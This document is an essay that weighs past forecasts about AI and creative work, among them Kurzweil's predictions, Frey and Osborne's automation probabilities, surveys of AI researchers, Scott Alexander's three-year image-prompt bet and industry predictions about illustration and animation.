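In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted what life would be like in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The amount of computation that a dollar buys had grown exponentially for about a century, so he extended the curve and asked what machines of each period could do. The reviewer in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* advised readers to take the predictions very seriously, partly because of Kurzweil's record. In 1990 he had predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998 and that most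 commercial music would come from computer-based synthesizers.

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded his own predictions for 2009. Of the 20 about the arts, he marked 18 correct and two partially correct. Some deserve it. Artists really had taken to working on screens, for example, and e-books and translation software were in wide use. Others depend on a generous reading:

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil's evidence | His grade |
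|---|---|---|
| Most visual art is a collaboration between artists and intelligent software | Red-eye removal, Photoshop's editing aids, computer-controlled film extras | Correct |
| Wall screens that change their pictures, some of them by software artists, are popular | Digital frames, airport video walls, a screen in his company's reception | Correct |
| Musicians routinely jam with "cybernetic musicians" | Automatic accompaniment, Apple's GarageBand, the game *Guitar Hero* | Correct |
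| Music made from the listener's own brainwaves is a popular genre | Relaxation devices, and a system that never reached the market | Partially correct |

A genre probably can't be partially popular when nobody sells the product. If removing red eyes from a photograph counts as collaboration with intelligent software, the prediction was much more modest than it sounded in 1999.

The number of predictions is also uncertain. Kurzweil counts 147 for 2009 in his document, while IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives his assessment of 108 from the same book. Splitting sentences can raise the count. In the arts list, one sentence about electronic instruments became two predictions, both marked correct. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that volunteers who graded his predictions on all subjects were less generous than he was. They found those for 2009 about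 evenly divided between right and wrong, and more than half of those for 2019 strongly wrong.

The book's forecast for art in 2019 was rather more accurate. It predicted that "virtual artists" would be emerging in all the arts by then and would be taken seriously, usually in association with people or organisations. In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait generated by a neural network for $432,500, on behalf of a French collective. Such artists were certainly emerging, but it is doubtful that many people took them seriously, since much of the interest was in the novelty of the sale.

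The weakness in Kurzweil's method is that a trend in computing power can show when a machine will be powerful enough for a task, but not when somebody will work out how to program it or whether people will want the result.

### How illustrators came to have a 4% risk

One of Kurzweil's examples was AARON, a program by the artist Harold Cohen that painted a new picture every two minutes. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) also discusses AARON but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about creative work.

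The two Oxford researchers thought a computer could produce something new fairly easily. The difficulty was in defining a good picture clearly enough for a program to use the definition, because tastes differ between cultures and change over time. Unless that problem was solved, they thought computers were unlikely to take over highly creative jobs in the next few decades.

To quantify this view, they first worked with a group of machine learning researchers to pick the 70 of 702 American occupations they felt surest about and label each 1 (automatable) or 0 (not). A job got a 1 only if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do *all* its tasks, given enough data.

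Next they described every job by nine traits from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. Three concern physical work: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped working positions. Two, originality and knowledge of the fine arts, represent creativity. The other four are social, such as negotiation and caring for others.

A statistical program then learned how the labels depend on the traits. It gives each job a score $f$, with similar scores for jobs that have similar traits, and converts the score into a probability:

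$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

A score of 0 means 50%. Roughly speaking, illustrators ended up with a score of −3.1, which gives 4%, and roofers with 2.2, which gives 90%. (The program also averages over its uncertainty about $f$, so these scores are approximate.) Here are some of the results for people who draw or design, with a few building trades for comparison:

| Occupation | Probability of automation |
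|---|---|
| Multimedia artists and animators | 1.5% |
| Architects | 1.8% |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 4.2% |
| Graphic designers | 8.2% |
| Electricians | 15% |
| Architectural and civil drafters | 52% |
| Carpenters | 72% |
| Cartographers and photogrammetrists | 88% |
| Roofers | 90% |

The Oxford researchers had not labelled illustrators, animators or graphic designers. These occupations got low figures because they resembled labelled ones, such as fashion designers, which had a 0.

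To check the method, Frey and Osborne trained the program on half the labelled jobs and tested it on the other half, a hundred times. Given one job labelled 1 and one labelled 0, it ranked the job labelled 1 higher about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels were consistent with the traits, but not that they were right about the future, because the test labels were also the experts' opinions.

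The program's estimates could even contradict the experts' labels. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* points out that restaurant servers were labelled 0, meaning not automatable, but the program gave them a 94% probability of automation. Frey and Osborne intended the program to correct labels in roughly this way, since they treated them as noisy guesses. But the result is awkward because they had chosen the jobs they were most confident about.

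The figures for drafters and cartographers are the most interesting for specialist illustration. Frey and Osborne considered drawing by strict rules much easier to automate than drawing freely. That is sensible for ordinary software, which now draws many maps and plans directly from data. Image models, however, have had more trouble with drawing by strict rules. They could make handsome free illustrations fairly early, but they still make mistakes with labels, capitals and ovules.

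### What the paper predicted and what readers took from it

The 4.2% was a prediction about an illustrator's whole job, including meeting clients and negotiating fees. If a machine could draw everything an illustrator draws but couldn't do the rest, the correct label would still be 0. The time limit was also loose, "perhaps a decade or two", which means 2023 to 2033. Frey and Osborne estimated what computers would be able to do, and expressly did not try to forecast how many people would work in each occupation.

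Many readers simplified the paper's claim. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Which careers are most likely to be automated?* (2015), correctly described the high-risk jobs as *capable* of automation, but did so in answer to the question of which jobs are safe. American Action Forum describes the 94% for restaurant servers as the chance of the job "going away". A reader could then easily assume that a job with a 4% risk consists of tasks that computers can't do. The paper was also very widely read. In a case study for REF 2021, the British assessment of university research, Oxford credited it with rekindling a worldwide debate about automation.

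So the image models of 2022 refuted the reason for the 4.2%, though not the figure itself. Frey and Osborne had assumed that somebody must write down what makes a picture good, but developers avoided this by training models on captioned pictures and then on people's votes. Frey and Osborne came close to anticipating this. They argued that, outside a few "bottlenecks" including creativity, computers could already do nearly any task if someone collected enough data, and making pictures turned out to be a task with plenty of data.

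Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne (2015), in *Creativity vs. Robots*, applied the same approach to creative jobs. They labelled some jobs as creative or not, trained a similar program on job traits to estimate how creative every other job was, and compared the results with the risk of automation. About 21% of American workers and 24% of British workers had highly creative jobs. Of those workers, 86% in the US and 87% in the UK were at low or no risk.

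This adds little independent confirmation, because originality was already one of the traits behind the automation figures, and the initial labels reflected a belief that creative work was hard to automate. A second program that picked out jobs requiring originality was therefore bound to find most of them safe from automation. The report's introduction even quotes two researchers who thought that, in specific contexts, learning machines could produce better work than their human designers.

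In a 2023 article, *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne accepted that AI could now do a wider range of work, including some they had thought of as creative, but maintained that their bottlenecks to automation had not disappeared. They also expected the new tools to help less skilled people produce content, which would increase competition for those already producing it. That warning is more useful to an illustrator than a 4% chance of automation, because many new competitors can lower fees even if no machine ever does the whole job.

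### What AI researchers expected

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked about tasks directly. In May and June 2016 they surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Each was asked when a few of 32 milestones would become feasible. These are some of the answers, with the dates they imply:

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Date | Position in late 2026 |
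|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 | 2022 | Missed the date |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 9.6 | 2026 | Met about three years early |
| Produce a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a given artist | 10.8 | 2027 | Probably met |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 11.4 | 2027 | Probably met |
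| Write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 33 | 2049 | Unclear |

Anyone can now generate a complete song with vocals as an audio file. In a 2025 survey for the streaming service Deezer, 97% of 9,000 people failed to tell AI music from human music. That November, an AI-generated country song topped Billboard's chart of country downloads. Neither fact is quite the required evidence, because the survey was not limited to experienced listeners comparing songs with one artist's work, and a few thousand sales can top the download chart. But the milestones concern what is feasible, and a real Top 40 place also depends on fame and marketing, so "probably met" seems fair. If so, the researchers' predicted dates for songs were good, though slightly too late.

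The forecast for novels is harder to judge. The fine-tuned version of ChatGPT beat trained writers in blind votes on passages of up to 450 words, but a novel is perhaps 200 times as long. No openly machine-written novel seems to have reached the bestseller list, though the forecast of 2049 still looks much too late.

These dates came from small groups, with 38 people answering about the Top 40 song and 27 about the novel. The respondents also disagreed widely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) tabulates the answers of 20 researchers on the Top 40 song. The median time to a 50% chance was 10 years, but individual answers ranged from 2 to 50 years.

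The published dates are not simply the middle answer, either. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to them, giving that person's probability that the milestone is feasible within $t$ years, and then averaged the curves:

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i(t)$$

The published date is when $\bar F(t)$, the average probability respondents give to the event happening by time $t$, reaches 50%. If half the respondents are nearly certain that a machine will write a bestseller within 10 years, and the other half are nearly certain that it will take more than 50 years, the average stays near 50% from year 10 to year 50. A slight change of opinion could then move the published date by about 40 years.

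### How the dates moved

Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents and about 250 estimates for each task.

The forecast for a song in the style of a particular artist barely changed. In 2016 the researchers expected it in 2027, and in 2023 they gave it at least an even chance by 2028. The date for a bestseller came forward from 2049 to 2033 at the latest. The 2033 limit is inferred from the 2023 paper's list of every task that the researchers expected to take more than ten years, which does not include the bestseller.

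Forecasts for individual tasks changed less from 2022 to 2023, although ChatGPT launched and image models spread during that time. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, with an average shift of one year. The forecast date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

Researchers hardly changed their general forecasts in the six years before image models and chatbots became popular, then shifted them by 13 years in about 14 months. This suggests they were reacting to products more than anticipating them.

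### What the wording did to the answers

Researchers gave very different dates for questions that ought to have similar answers. In 2016, those asked when machines would outperform people at every *task* predicted a 50% chance within 45 years, while those asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply predicted a 50% chance within 122 years. The gap was still about 70 years in 2023.

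Grace and colleagues don't know why researchers gave different forecasts for tasks and occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. They suggest that people asked about occupations may think of adoption, even though the question told them not to. If so, the researchers confused what machines can do with what people will adopt, as many of Frey and Osborne's readers did.

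The form of the question also affects the answers. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities ("When will there be a 50% chance?"), and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years ("How likely is it within 20 years?"). The two should agree, but in 2023 respondents who gave years put machines that can do every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put them 34 years away. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the published dates combine them equally.

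A 2023 survey counted a creative milestone as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build the system in less than a year if it chose to. An earlier survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, had instead asked when milestones would be achieved and made public. The date of feasibility could be much earlier, because a lab might be able to produce a bestselling novel years before any publisher risked one.

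### Physical work first, creative work last?

When OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the conventional wisdom a decade earlier was that AI would affect physical work first, then office work, and perhaps one day creative work. He thought the opposite order now looked likely.

Frey and Osborne do fit this description fairly well. They expected a first wave of automation to take most jobs in transport, logistics, office support and production. After a plateau, a second wave would depend on machines acquiring creative and social intelligence. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a similar order. They predicted that machines would be able to fold laundry by 2022, drive a truck by 2027, work in a shop by 2031 and write a bestseller by 2049.

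Both groups expected routine physical work to be automated first, but neither thought all physical work would be automated early. Frey and Osborne expected robots to go on struggling with cluttered spaces and irregular objects for a decade or two, which is partly why electricians had a risk of only 15%. The 2016 survey put surgeons last of all these jobs, in 2053.

Some people had expected a different order. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that it is comparatively easy to make a computer do well on intelligence tests, and very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He was writing about reasoning, not painting, but his argument was a good reason to doubt that roofers would be automated before illustrators. In May 2016 a World Economic Forum article predicted that machines would leave people less and less room to do creative work themselves, and advised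 aspiring artists to learn to code instead of learning to paint. The article was right about the direction of change, but coding was the wrong skill to recommend, since image models take their instructions in ordinary language.

By autumn 2023 the researchers had partly changed their minds. They predicted that machines would be able to wire a new house in 2040, well after being able to imitate a hit artist. Even so, when some of them were asked to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, 39 answers fell under arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. Computer and mathematical jobs got the most answers, with 91.

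Machines learned to make pictures early, probably for two reasons. The internet already held billions of pictures with captions, whereas nobody has recorded roof repairs on that scale in a form a robot could learn from. A user can also throw away a bad picture and lose only a few cents, but a badly laid roof leaks. Both reasons are weaker for specialist illustration, where examples are scarce and a mistake can mislead a surgeon.

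The predicted order of automation has therefore reversed for many tasks, but much less clearly for whole jobs. Lucy Smith's night at Kew with the giant water lily involved both creative and physical work. An image model can now produce a convincing pen-and-ink flower in less than a minute, but a person still has to be in the greenhouse when the real flower opens, dissect it before morning and count the ovules.

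## What did the three-year bet on image prompts settle?

Most early predictions about machine art were too vague to judge fairly, but in June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander and a commenter called Vitor made a $100 bet with a deadline, five fixed prompts and a judge. Alexander won on the day of the deadline, when GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly. This is good evidence that image models had learned to correctly arrange the things named in a short prompt. It is much weaker evidence about specialist styles, because the bet was judged mostly on what the pictures contained, with little attention to craft.

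### The claim and the terms

The argument began after Alexander tried to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, then about two months old, and it kept muddling his instructions. A request for a woman with a raven on her shoulder could produce a creature that was half woman and half raven. DALL-E 2 lacked compositionality, the ability to combine the parts of a description correctly. Given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick, for example, a model has to put the lipstick on the fox.

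Alexander thought a slightly better language model would fix most of these mistakes, perhaps within months. Vitor thought the mistakes showed that systems like DALL-E lacked an internal model of the world, and that they did well only when a vague request left plenty of room for interpretation. Vitor called a true solution "AI-complete", meaning roughly as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence.

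Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* gives Alexander's reasons. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, had published simple questions that the language model GPT-2 got wrong. Alexander tried nine of them on a newer version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He expected image models to improve in the same way, and thought that a DALL-E 3 would arrive in a year or two that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different". He admitted that this didn't prove Marcus wrong about intelligence.

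Under the bet, Alexander would choose the best image model available on 1 June 2025 and generate ten images that day for each of five prompts. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of its ten images was correct in every detail, and Alexander needed three successes to win. If the two bettors disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

These rules set a strict standard for each picture but allow ten attempts per prompt. Suppose a model has a 7% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It then has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten attempts at a prompt ($1-0.93^{10}$), and a 53% chance of succeeding on at least three of the five prompts, which would have won the bet for Alexander.

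### From zero to five

DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts in June 2022. These are the three later rounds that an outside judge ruled on:

| Prompt | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder, key in its mouth | No: raven on the head, no key in its mouth | No: no key in any of ten | Yes |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | Yes | Yes: nine of ten | Yes |
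| Digital art: child riding a llama through a desert, bell on its tail | No: graders split over the bell | No: bell never near the tail | Yes |
| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick | No: no lipstick | No: two of ten came close | Yes |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | No: no farmer, no cathedral, ball mostly orange | Yes: two of ten | Yes |
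| **Total** | **1** | **2** | **5** |

In the first of these rounds, Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He credited Google's Imagen with three of the five prompts, those for the cat, the llama and the basketball. Because Imagen would not draw people, he had replaced them with robots, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. He later wrote that the two sides had agreed on robots. Vitor denied this in a 2025 comment on Astral Codex Ten and complained that Alexander had announced the win without asking.

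Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings to AI developers, had ten of its graders check the Imagen pictures. Nine accepted the best cat picture. The ten split evenly on the best llama picture, in which the supposed bell was a globe on the llama's rump. The company also asked people to guess the prompts from the pictures alone, and nobody mentioned a farmer, a cathedral or lipstick in the published guesses. Alexander accepted the score of one out of five and agreed to wait.

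The next round was closer than its score shows. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen (2024) reports that five graders from the same company marked ten pictures per prompt from each model. Midjourney failed on all 50 of its pictures. DALL-E 3 passed on the cat and the farmer, and two of its fox pictures nearly gave Alexander his third success. Chen showed those two to people who write image prompts for a living, without telling them the prompt. In one picture, they saw a fox in red lipstick floating in front of the astronaut, who wasn't holding it. In the other, they saw the astronaut holding the fox but mistook the lipstick for a tongue or a cherry.

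By Alexander's own count, Google's Imagen 3 got three of the five image prompts right in December 2024. He asked Chen for a ruling, got no reply, and let the bet continue.

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* shows the final set of images, which GPT-4o produced on 1 June 2025 with one attempt per prompt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won. The basketball looked rather orange, but a yellow tint made everything else in the picture look orange too, and Gwern was willing to call it red.

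The same post mistakenly dates the winning model to May 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) is dated 25 March, so the model was available almost ten weeks before the deadline and could probably have won then. Vitor replied that the prompts had been a bit too easy, but that a two-year bet would have had the opposite result. That seems right, since the highest score a judge had accepted by June 2024 was two.

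### Right about the direction, wrong about the date

Other people forecast the bet too. In December 2022, *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), on the forecast-pooling site Metaculus, asked whether a model would win during 2023, as judged by Edwin Chen. The page shows 85 forecasters and a probability of 90%. On Manifold, a prediction market where users bet play money, the probability was 62% while people waited for Chen's verdict. Chen decided that no model had won.

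The Brier scores (the squared gap between the probability and the outcome) are $0.90^2=0.81$ for Metaculus and $0.62^2=0.38$ for the market. Both are worse than the 0.25 that always saying 50% would have scored. One question isn't enough to tell which site forecasts better, and the two forecasts may come from different dates.

Both crowds did expect image models to solve these prompts, which happened about 15 months after the end of 2023. To see how much the date matters, imagine three people who forecast a win by the end of 2023 and a win by 1 June 2025:

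| Invented forecaster | By end of 2023 (no) | By 1 June 2025 (yes) | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 90% | 90% | 0.41 |
| Sceptic | 10% | 10% | 0.41 |
| Patient optimist | 30% | 80% | 0.065 |

The enthusiast and the sceptic tie, although the enthusiast better understood where the technology was heading. The patient optimist does far better than either by spreading the probability over several years. Someone who is sure a model will eventually draw a correct botanical plate still has to estimate how likely that is to happen next year.

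Forecasters also had to predict how Chen would judge the pictures. *2023 prediction evaluations* describes a bet that Zvi Mowshowitz made in February 2023 against a win, when the market stood at about 71%. He had noticed that Chen's standard was closer to whether people could reconstruct the prompt from the picture than to whether the picture fitted the prompt, which made it harder to meet. Many forecasters had probably asked whether they themselves would accept the pictures.

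Even so, Chen's strictness doesn't fully explain the result. DALL-E 3 never put the bell near the llama's tail or the key in the raven's mouth, so a more lenient judge could have found a third success only in the fox pictures.

### Did five prompts settle compositionality?

In his victory post, Alexander treated the result as a sign that AI had mastered the skill. Marcus replied the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He agreed that Alexander had won the bet but argued that success on five prompts doesn't establish a general ability. The prompts had also been public for three years, so a developer could have trained on them, or on similar pictures made for the purpose.

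To support this, Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

However, this prompt is both new and much harder than the ones in the bet. Either difference could cause a failure, so a failure wouldn't show that GPT-4o had memorised the old prompts. A fairer check is a new prompt of the old difficulty. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reported that models did about as well on such prompts. One reader suggested a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit that wears eyeshadow, and found the resulting picture convincing. These checks were informal, but they make memorisation an unlikely explanation for the win.

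Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who often writes with Marcus, ran a more systematic test. It used 17 prompts from autumn 2022, most of them for ordinary things with odd or missing parts, such as a rabbit with four ears or a violin without a bridge. Davis gave ChatGPT three chances at each prompt and explained what was wrong after every failure.

The model did badly in the first retest, *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2024). When asked for four ears, it drew two and made them larger with each correction. In *Don't ride this bike*, Marcus and Davis (2024) counted 13 failures out of 17 and concluded that the system had improved only slightly in two years. They suggested that reliably connecting language with the visual world might require altogether new approaches.

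Eight months later, in a July 2025 rerun with the same title, GPT-4o failed on only four of the 11 prompts that Davis (2025) counts as failures in the earlier test, plus one new prompt. That count of 11 is two lower than before, so a couple of the old pictures must have been debatable. In the rerun, the rabbit had four ears on the first attempt and the violin had no bridge. Asked for a bicycle without wheels, the model left one on and then couldn't draw an unbroken chain.

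These prompts had also been public since 2022, and that had done little to help the model Davis tested in November 2024. Davis used ChatGPT-4o in both tests, but the image generator changed between them. In 2024, ChatGPT-4o passed requests to DALL-E 3, while from March 2025 GPT-4o made the images itself.

That complicates the original argument between Alexander and Vitor. Alexander had expected a bigger version of the same kind of system to solve the problem. DALL-E 3 arrived on schedule and scored two out of five. The model that scored five had image generation built into a language model that had learned from pictures and text together. This fits Alexander's remark that a better language model would solve most of the problem, but it also partly supports Marcus and Davis, who had said a new approach might be necessary. OpenAI has not published enough about either system to show how much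 of the gain came from size, the new design or better training data.

### Harder prompts and newer models

Alexander himself found a prompt that GPT-4o didn't follow exactly. For his victory post, he asked for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under one arm, reading a newspaper with a given headline, and with a raven on its shoulder holding a key. GPT-4o put the raven on a sort of second shoulder, almost an arm's length from the fox's neck. Alexander compared the model to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and guessed that the solution would be a model that plans a picture, draws part of it and checks the prompt again.

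Some 2026 products work partly like this. According to Everypixel's *GPT Image 2.0 Production Benchmark*, OpenAI's April 2026 model plans before it draws and then checks its own output. It can do things that earlier models couldn't. In June 2025, Marcus (*Image generation*) asked Google's Imagen 4 for a horse riding an astronaut, a test he had used since 2022, and none of the four pictures was correct. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a ChatGPT Images 2.0 picture of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. The figures were in the right order, although the astronaut had toes that could grip.

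Image models still have trouble with the parts of things they draw. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher describes asking every new image model for an art deco spider without its left front leg. ChatGPT Images 2.0 was the first to remove a leg, but it removed the wrong one, and when asked to correct the mistake, it drew a spider with five legs.

Labels are another weak point. In *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"*, Marcus describes a labelled bicycle from a newer OpenAI model that looks impressive at first glance. But the rear-brake label points to the large gear on the back wheel, and a spoke label points to empty space. Marcus then asked for a tall tandem with a rack and panniers, and the model put the rear derailleur inside the back wheel. He concedes that the average person couldn't draw such a tandem either, but a mechanic would see the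 errors at once. In August 2026, Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* commented on a badly labelled map in a presentation, made with OpenAI tools.

In *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) expect that scaling alone won't fix such problems. They argue that captions almost never mention what is absent from a picture, and that the usual tests reward plausible images over ones that meet every condition. The first point would explain the spider and the bicycle without wheels quite well. But the lack of such captions doesn't make these prompts impossible, since GPT-4o did draw the violin without a bridge.

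Most of these 2026 examples are single pictures that somebody found striking, so we can't work out a success rate from them. GenOlympiad, the test of difficult prompts, is better evidence. GPT-Image-2.5's strict score on it more than doubled when a language model rewrote the prompts first, but it was still low. So planning helps a lot, as Alexander guessed, but it is still easy to write prompts that the best models fail on. Marcus offered him a new bet that this would remain true at the end of 2027.

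The spider and the bicycle are more relevant to specialist illustration than the llama, because a botanical plate needs the exact number of parts, correctly arranged, with each letter beside the part it labels.

### How little the judges asked of the style

Two of the five prompts named crafts with strict conventions, stained glass and pixel art. But Alexander needed only three successes, so he could have failed both and still won with the cat, llama and fox prompts.

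The rule that a scene must be correct "in every particular" could have covered style, and the graders sometimes mentioned style. Chen noted that none of Midjourney's farmers was quite pixel art, and Alexander rejected Imagen 3's raven because the picture wasn't stained glass. Both objections were that the pictures didn't look like the requested medium, which is the lowest standard a specialist would apply.

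When style and content conflicted, graders usually gave more weight to content. One of Surge AI's graders thought DALL-E 2 had made better stained glass than Imagen, but still preferred Imagen's picture because DALL-E 2 had turned the robot into a raven. Another objected that the winning cat picture from 2022 didn't look like an oil painting, but the other nine passed it.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, who was not a judge, examined the craft in the final set most closely. The commenter pointed out that many of the dark lines in GPT-4o's leaded window stop without joining others, especially around the woman's face. In a real window, those lines are strips of lead called cames, which must join up around each piece of glass to hold the pieces together. Glass cut to GPT-4o's design would not hold together. The commenter would have scored the set four out of five, and also had doubts about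 the fox, which lacked a proper snout.

Alexander still wins without the window and the orange-looking basketball, because three successes remain. He loses only if the fox is disqualified too. But for anyone interested in stained glass, the commenter's objection is more informative than the official result. A glazier could check a generated window by tracing each piece of glass to see whether lead surrounds it, and a short program could check whether the farmer's pixels line up on a single grid. Neither Surge AI's published verdicts nor Gwern's ruling mentions a check of this kind.

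## Which predictions made since 2022 about illustrators, animators and films have come true?

The bet between Alexander and Vitor had fixed prompts and a judge. Most other predictions about AI pictures and films since 2022 had neither, and many came from people with a financial interest in the answer. Predictions that AI pictures would improve have mostly come true, but predictions that AI would soon make whole films, or do 90% of the work on them, were too early. Demand for routine freelance work seems to have fallen, but it's unclear how many of the creative job losses since 2022 were caused by AI.

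### An investor's timeline for pictures

In September 2022, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published *Generative AI*, one of the most widely shared forecasts. The firm already had money in the field, and the piece ends by asking founders to get in touch. Workweek's *AI Arrives* (2022) remarked that Sequoia was practically asking people to start AI companies.

Sequoia predicted in a chart in the essay that image models would produce mock-ups in about 2023, final drafts in about 2025, and work better than that of professional artists, designers and photographers in about 2030. It warned that "2025 and beyond is just a guess". In 2022 people used the pictures as drafts to start from, such as several options for a logo or a building, and Sequoia expected them to improve until they were "good enough to use as the final product".

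The 2025 date was about right for adverts and logos. Fortune (2025) describes an experiment by business professors at New York University and Emory University, who compared beauty adverts that were made by human experts, edited by AI, or made entirely by AI. The adverts made entirely by AI appealed most to consumers. The date was too early for architecture, because the best AI agents of mid-2026 still could not deliver a floor plan and matching renders that a client would accept. The 2030 forecast has four years left and will be hard to judge, because Sequoia didn't say who would decide that a draft was better than a professional's.

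The forecast also became broader as others repeated it. The Decoder's *Sequoia Capital bets on generative AI* (2022) captioned the chart as a forecast that AI for code, language and images would largely replace or comprehensively complement human labour by 2030. Sequoia's essay did say that AI might completely replace "certain functions", but it also said that other work would thrive on collaboration between people and AI, and its dates for images referred only to the quality of the drafts. Readers of Frey and Osborne had made much the same mistake, treating estimates of what machines could do as forecasts about jobs.

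A year later, Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI's Act Two* reviewed the firm's earlier predictions. The first mistake it listed was that progress had been faster than expected. Sequoia had thought "Hollywood-quality videos" were nearly a decade away, and now cited a festival of AI films as evidence that they had arrived. This was too hard on the original forecast, because AI video tools in 2023 made clips lasting a few seconds, which directors had to stitch together. The review also reports that only 14% of the median generative AI app's monthly users opened it on a given day, compared with 85% for WhatsApp, so people were trying these tools much more often than they were coming to rely on them.

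In November 2022, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made the bolder prediction that AI would replace artists long before it replaced programmers (a16z, 2022). It said image generation had already improved efficiency and cost by "many orders of magnitude", while programmers with AI still had to program. The prediction about artists may be right for quick pictures that nobody will check. But the comparison with programmers has held up poorly, because coding agents are now everyday tools for developers.

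David Holz, the founder of Midjourney, made a narrower and more accurate prediction. The Decoder reports that in autumn 2022 he thought AI might produce 30 pictures a second in as little as two years. An open program called StreamDiffusion exceeded that speed on a single gaming graphics card in December 2023, though its pictures were small and fairly rough.

### McKinsey moves its dates

In June 2023 the consultancy McKinsey published *The Economic Potential of Generative AI*, which revised its estimates of when machines would reach human level in various abilities. McKinsey had previously given 2027 as the earliest year machines would match the median person at understanding language, and it changed this to 2023. It also brought forward its dates for creativity and moved the midpoint of its range for automating half of today's work activities to 2045, about a decade earlier than before.

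McKinsey's revision to earlier dates for creativity looks reasonable if creativity means making a presentable everyday picture, but we can infer little from it about professional illustration. McKinsey's two levels were the median person and the top quarter of people, and most people draw badly. A model could draw better than 75% of people and still be useless to a botanist who needs a drawing with the right number of ovules.

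Unlike most of the other forecasters, McKinsey distinguished the date when a machine could do an activity from the later date when employers would find it worth using.

### A film within two years

Joe Russo, who co-directed *Avengers: Endgame*, told the film site Collider in April 2023 that in "two years" AI would be able to make a movie. The A.V. Club's *Avengers* understood him to mean a convincing film made entirely by AI. Winter Is Coming's *Avengers director Joe Russo thinks we’ll see a fully AI movie* (2023) is dated 25 April, so the deadline fell in late April 2025. Russo also described a viewer asking a streaming service for a romantic comedy starring the viewer and Marilyn Monroe.

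On a lenient reading, he was right, because *Where the Robots Grow*, an animated feature of nearly an hour and a half that its British studio promoted as AI-made, came out in October 2024. But people planned and assembled it, and it didn't reach a large audience. Nobody could order a good romantic comedy from a streaming service in April 2025. A year later, Futurism's *AI: Endgame* (2026) revisited the prediction and found "nothing even close to an AI-generated blockbuster" in cinemas.

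Russo never said the film had to be a blockbuster, so Futurism's standard is stricter than his prediction. A fairer test is whether a viewer who didn't know how the film was made would have watched it to the end and thought it was a normal film. He was probably wrong by that standard too, though it depends on the viewer's patience.

### A tenth of the artists within three years

Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of DreamWorks Animation, made a prediction whose deadline passed last month. At a conference in Singapore on 9 November 2023, he recalled that a world-class animated film used to take 500 artists five years and added, "I don’t think it will take 10% of that three years from now," as reported in Cartoon Brew's *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%*.

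Katzenberg's phrase "10% of that" is ambiguous. Five hundred artists for five years is 2,500 artist-years, and a tenth of that is 250, for example 125 artists for two years. If he meant a tenth of the artists *and* a tenth of the time, it would be 50 artists for six months, which is 25 artist-years and a cut of 99%. Cartoon Brew's headline refers to labour and production time, while The Peninsula's *AI will cut cost of animated films by 90%, Jeff Katzenberg says* (2023) and TheWrap's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Says Animated Films Costs Could Plummet 90% With AI* refer to costs, which also include actors, music and offices. TheWrap also notes that Katzenberg is a founding partner of an investment firm.

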